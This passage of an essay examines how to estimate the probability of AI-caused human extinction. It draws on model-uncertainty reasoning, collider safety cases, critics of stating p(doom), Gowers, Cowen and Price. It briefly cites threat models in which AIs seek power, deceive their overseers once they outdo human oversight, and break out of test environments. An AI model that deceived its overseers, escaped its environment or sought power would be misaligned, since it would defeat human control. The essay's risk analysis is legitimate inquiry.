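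The record is even less informative about extinction. If a past extinction warning had come true, nobody would be alive to read the record, so any list of these warnings must contain only ones that didn't come true, whether the danger was large or small. Lists of smaller disasters don't have this problem, because people survive to write them down.

### What only a frequency can show

Szilard's chain reaction shows that a prediction can be right even when the person making it can't say how a crucial step would work. Anyone who rejects an AI risk argument just because it has a gap would, by the same rule, have rejected nuclear energy in 1934. Von Neumann's forecast shows that such a prediction can also fail, even when an outstanding scientist makes it. We can't estimate from these two cases how often such predictions succeed or fail.

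To find out whether predictions without a known mechanism come true less often than those with one, somebody would have to collect both kinds from a fixed set of sources, classify them by what was known at the time, and score them all by a rule chosen in advance. If half of the predictions with known mechanisms came true by their deadlines but only a fifth of the others did, a missing mechanism would cut the odds by a factor of four, from 1:1 to 1:4. Someone who would give an AI takeover a 10% chance if its mechanism were known could apply the same reduction and arrive at about 2.7%. An initial estimate of 50% would fall to 20%.

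None of the scored lists separates out predictions made before anyone knew how the technology would work. The closest substitute is Arb's difficulty rating, which was highest for predictions that had no trend behind them. Of the resolved predictions that Arb rated as difficult, 40% came true, compared with 45% of the rest. The scorers knew how things had turned out, though, and the highest rating was labelled "prescient", a word people are more likely to use for a prediction that came true. The small difference may therefore understate how much less accurate predictions are when there is no trend to follow.

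A reader would also have to decide which success rate to use. The claim that AI will take over is partly a prediction about technology, and the scored lists of such predictions have success rates of around 45%. It is also partly a warning of disaster, and such warnings have a much worse record. The technology lists are relevant to whether people will build a superintelligence, but they contain almost nothing about whether a new technology will turn on the people who made it. Using 45% for the whole claim would therefore give the later steps a success rate that nobody has measured.

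## Giving a probability when the argument itself may be wrong

In 1933 Rutherford argued carefully that nobody would get useful power from atoms, but his argument was flawed. A listener who couldn't find the flaw should still have allowed for the chance that there was one. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to allow for model uncertainty, the chance that the argument or model behind an estimate is wrong, when the subject is a catastrophe.

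### Adding the chance of a flaw

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Its authors can calculate that number only by assuming that their own argument is sound. For a disaster X, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is flawed) × P(flawed)

An argument is "sound" here if its theory, model and calculations are all good enough to give the right probability. P(X given it is flawed) is the probability a person would give X after learning that the argument was flawed.

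Ord and colleagues give the report a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and use a fallback risk of one in 1,000 if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. The same doubt would hardly change a larger estimate. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the overall risk would be 9.99%.

They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise the estimate to one in a million, the result is about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the report's figure.

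### How often careful arguments fail

Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model, that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious flaws must be higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

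A calculation with correct arithmetic can still give a wrong answer if the model leaves something out. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. Sometimes the underlying theory is incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from inside.

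The paper's main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more strange matter. They put the chance below two in a billion per year, partly because stars have survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays throughout space. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

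The safety case did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate for accelerators was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. A flawed argument can overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it, so P(flawed) is not the probability that the conclusion is wrong.

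Physicists gave several arguments that the larger collider, at CERN in Geneva, wouldn't create a dangerous black hole. Theory predicted that any black holes would evaporate immediately. If they didn't, other physics made dangerous ones unlikely. If that was wrong too, cosmic rays should already have made black holes that destroyed the dense stars astronomers still see. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the earlier ones fail, so the estimate used if an argument fails matters less. Ord and colleagues thought this was the right approach, but still wanted more work on the chance that all the arguments were wrong.

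### Two arguments about AI

Most estimates of AI risk are far higher than one in a billion, but the arguments behind them are much less reliable than calculations in physics. Nobody has measured how reliable they are. Suppose a reader thinks an argument for low risk and an argument for high risk are each 60% likely to be sound.

| | Argument for low risk | Argument for high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the argument is sound | 1% | 95% |
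| Chance that it is sound | 60% | 60% |
| Fallback | 10% | 5% |
| Contribution of the argument | 0.6 points | 57 points |
| Contribution of the fallback | 4 points | 2 points |
| **Overall risk** | **4.6%** | **59%** |

The fallbacks differ because the risk looks higher if an argument for safety turns out to be wrong, and lower if an argument for catastrophe does.

In the low-risk case, 87% of the total comes from the fallback, which the argument itself does not support. In the high-risk case, the fallback adds only 2 points, but a fallback of 50% would raise the total to 77%. The fallback has a weight of 40% in both cases, so raising it by 10 points raises the total by 4 points.

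Very high and very low estimates both need very reliable arguments. If an argument puts the risk at 95%, and the estimate without it would be 5%, the argument must be at least 94% likely to be sound to keep the overall estimate above 90%. If an argument puts the risk at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction, and the estimate without it would be 10%, the argument must also be about 94% likely to be sound to keep the overall estimate below 1%.

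The formula corrects the probability an argument produces, not a person's overall opinion. Bentham's Bulldog got 2.6% directly by multiplying the probabilities of five stages, so a reader could reasonably apply the low-risk column's values to it and get 5.6%. Carlsmith already tried to adjust his 5% for the poor record of detailed pictures of the future, so applying the formula to it would count some of the same doubt twice.

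### Where a fallback could come from

When an argument may be wrong, past frequencies can serve as a fallback, but people disagree about which ones to use. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander imagines one person pointing out that none of a hundred major inventions has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. Another replies that about a dozen times a more intelligent species has replaced a less intelligent one and wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. Anthropologists don't know that each of those species wiped out the one before. Either way, choosing a frequency requires arguing that AI is more like one group than the other, and that argument may also be flawed.

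Alexander writes that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That figure depends on how the person divides up the possibilities, even though it seems a natural fallback when an argument has failed completely. If the possibilities are "AI causes extinction" and "it doesn't", each gets 50%. If the second is split into "AI takes control but spares people", "AI helps people" and "AI changes little", extinction gets 25%. A reader also rarely knows nothing, since an argument can fail at one step while the evidence for its other steps still holds.

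A better fallback may come from a second argument, as it did for the collider at CERN. Suppose a reader has two independent arguments, each 60% likely to be sound, and that one gives a 1% risk and the other 3%. If the reader uses the second only when the first fails, and a 10% fallback when both fail, the total is:

(0.6 × 1%) + (0.4 × 0.6 × 3%) + (0.4 × 0.4 × 10%) ≈ 2.9%

The weight of the fallback has dropped from 40% to 16%. But if both arguments relied on the premise that people would notice a dangerous AI in time, one mistake could invalidate both, and the second argument would help much less.

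Other people's estimates can also serve as a fallback. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Using 10% as a fallback because of this survey is sensible only if those researchers didn't get their numbers from the argument that failed.

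### The dispute over Hubinger's 10%

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted on X in September 2026 that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. CBS News reported that a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Cooper didn't need to worry about that. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks but thought constant talk of extinction had made AI's existing harms worse.

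Others objected to the number itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts are based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of flights, but nobody has data on extinction caused by AI. She doesn't think averaging experts' answers helps, because that only combines many baseless numbers into one. She also quotes a paper on a survey of thousands of AI researchers, which found signs that they weren't accurate forecasters.

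Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, worries more about how the public will understand such a number. Most people who hear "10%" from a senior scientist assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but AI researchers have nothing comparable for extinction. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. He also thinks AI poses serious risks, but wants people to explain how things could go wrong without inventing a probability.

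Shendruk and Gold are right that data is lacking on extinction itself, but people have evidence about some earlier steps, such as how fast AI is improving and whether agents break out of test environments. Data is scarcest for the last steps, where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most. This scarcity is as much a reason to doubt a confident estimate of 0.1% as a confident estimate of 10%.

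Shendruk's article shows how easily such an estimate changes when people repeat it. She restates Hubinger's claim as a more than 10% chance of destruction "by 2030", but the claim covered a decade, which from September 2026 ends in 2036. If the chance over ten years were exactly 10% and the risk were the same every year, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 4%.

### In defence of stating a number

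Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, thinks that AI researchers who give a probability mean only to describe their own uncertainty, which is the usual defence for giving one, but that listeners hear more than this. If a financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05% chance of disappearing, and later admitted to having guessed, you would be angry even if the guess was sincere.

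Valentine suggests warning, before giving the number, that no good models exist and that researchers disagree about basic assumptions. This is accurate, but people will probably quote the number without the warning. Quoting the median from a survey avoids that problem but leaves out what the speaker thinks. Phrases such as "a small but serious chance" are safe to repeat but much less informative than a number. Gold advises leaving out the number, which is also much less informative.

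Other critics thought AI companies were exaggerating the danger to promote their products or to win rules that would shut out competitors. Alexander replies that most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics with no ties to AI companies, and that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before founding them. That month, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about existential risk from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that mathematicians can see how worrying the speed of development is without relying on the companies. The letter is good evidence that the concern isn't just marketing, but weaker evidence for any particular p(doom), because skill in mathematics helps someone judge how quickly AI is improving at mathematics, not whether it will take over.

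Harford says people make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to help with decisions. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machine would provide it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and games consoles.

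A single p(doom) has the same weakness. Suppose two people both give 10%, but one is thinking mainly of terrorists using AI to make a disease and the other of an AI that seeks power for itself. Controls on laboratory equipment might remove most of the risk the first person has in mind, but very little of the second's. Benthall (2026) makes a related complaint in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He defines risk as the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. The exposure is clear enough, since it includes every human life, but "AI" is too vague to describe the hazard. Listing the steps with a probability for each would address both Benthall's and Harford's objections better than giving a single total.

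### Gowers's layers

The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, founded by Jacob Tsimerman, because he didn't know how worried to be about AI and the stakes were so high. Gowers (2026) tries to work out the answer for himself in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, and describes the debate as a series of layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to people when they first think about the subject. The next layer contains the common replies, the one after that contains the answers to those replies, and so on.

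In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which remains unpublished. Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks he offered little more than bottom-layer arguments. MIRI's claim that an AI only has to steer persistently towards an outcome is a ready reply, and Grace's doubts about the word "goal-directed" are an answer to that reply.

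Gowers is still far too uncertain to recommend a particular view. He wants people who dismiss the risk to realise that there are replies to their first objections, and that they need to answer those replies.

The layers of objection and reply matter when estimating P(sound). Someone who has heard an argument and one good objection may think the argument has only a 20% chance of being sound. If the objection has a standard reply they haven't heard, 20% is probably too low. If that reply also has a well-known answer, 20% may be about right. Someone who knows there are further layers should usually avoid a P(sound) near 0% or 100% until they have followed a few of them.

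Gowers also gives a reason to act that doesn't depend on the value of p(doom). If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average, whether the risk falls from 1% to 0.9% or from 50% to 49.9%. But the 0.1 figure is also unsupported, and Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably reduce the risk far more.

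### Who has to fill the gap

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the people who predict catastrophe should provide a mathematical model of it. On the EconTalk podcast in 2023, he said he had asked many well-informed people for a model of how the world would end, and nobody had produced one (quoted in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*). For COVID-19 and climate change, people can examine models and test them against data.

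Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that natural selection favours AIs over humans and gave a probability of doom above 80%. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen asked him for a model in which people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so that for a while AIs evolve to please people, and in which people can also reward AIs for good work, as employers do with staff. He also asked how thoroughly Hendrycks thought a model should be tested before he announced such a figure.

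Readers of Cowen's challenge disagreed about whether a model would help. One pointed to Carlsmith's six premises but doubted that Cowen would like them. Another had built a simple model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses when AIs become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. This reader said Cowen agreed that the model was cool but wasn't evidence. A third thought that any mathematical model made so early would only give the appearance of knowledge that nobody had.

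A model would show which assumptions the 80% depends on, so two people could argue about the same assumption. But it would fill in only one part of the formula, the probability if the argument is sound. The designers of Castle Bravo had a detailed model based on well-tested physics and were still wrong by a factor of about two or more. A model of how AIs evolve would also need values nobody has measured, such as how much ruthlessness customers want in an AI.

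The lack of a model also doesn't make the risk small. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely. He wrote that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, and that extinction from AI is a distant possibility, like every other imagined future. Astral Codex Ten calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the inference that things will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but that wouldn't be a reason to relax.

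Extinction could be likely even if every specific scenario is unlikely, just as the chess engine Stockfish is almost certain to win even though any particular way of winning is improbable. Cowen would need to show that only a few of the possible futures end in extinction. Alexander, whose own estimate was 33%, complained that "distant possibility" could mean anything from 1% to 33%.

His summary is a little unfair to Cowen, who also had reasons for going ahead that didn't depend on AI being safe. Cowen thought the period of slow technological change was ending anyway, that AI would bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and that China might otherwise take the lead. He supported alignment work and had funded some of it. He also warned that destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend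 to become pessimistic. That tendency is a good reason to lower an estimate someone reached by imagining disasters, but it doesn't show how far to lower it.

### When high stakes lower the bar

The philosopher Huw Price puts more of the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Institutions already follow this rule. Emergency rooms treat many patients for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

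His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, while its engineers thought the chance was about 1 in 100.

Price suggests that the acceptable risk for a danger to the whole species should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly 1 in 10 million. Few arguments for safety could meet that standard. Suppose a sceptic's argument puts the risk at 1 in 10 million and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the risk is 1% when the argument is flawed, the total risk is about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the acceptable level.

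Price's rule is about when to take a warning seriously, not what to believe, so it is compatible with Thorstad's view that people who predict an intelligence explosion need to provide strong evidence. Similarly, a doctor can order a test for a heart attack while thinking that the patient probably isn't having one.

How low the bar should be also depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a life is worth $1 million, so that eight billion lives are worth $8 quadrillion. Spending $10 billion on research would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than about 1 in 800,000. A worldwide halt to AI development that cost $100 trillion would have to reduce the risk by more than 1.25 percentage points. Someone whose p(doom) is 1% could support the research but not the halt, because a 1% risk can't fall by 1.25 points. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% could support both if the halt removed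 more than an eighth of the risk. These values are only illustrative, but they suggest, in answer to Harford, that a rough p(doom) matters much more for expensive precautions than for cheap ones.

Critics object that Price's rule could justify almost anything, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a quadrillion people by magic unless you hand over $10. If you give the threat even a one in a trillion chance of being real, refusing causes 1,000 deaths on average, so it seems you should pay. The stranger could also answer any doubts by threatening more people.

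Price replies that people's probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. This separates AI from the mugger's threat only if the probabilities deserve some trust, which Shendruk and Gold dispute. Price accepts that the probabilities aren't objective but thinks they differ only in degree from estimates of shuttle risk, since NASA had no large trials of its shuttles either. That difference is large, because the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while nobody has built a superintelligence.

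If the calculation includes only the eight billion people now alive, an AI researcher also can't raise the stakes at will, as the mugger can. At a probability of one in a trillion, the expected loss would be less than a hundredth of a life. The objection becomes much stronger if the calculation also includes everyone who might live before the sun burns out, because even a tiny probability of so large a loss could outweigh any present sacrifice.

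Ord and colleagues considered a similar objection, that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. For AI they probably don't cancel exactly, since people have offered specific reasons why it might be dangerous, but a fair calculation has to include both the risk of building it and the risk of not building it. If building advanced AI added a 3% risk of extinction but removed a 1% risk from pandemics and other causes, the net increase to weigh against its other benefits would be about 2 percentage points.
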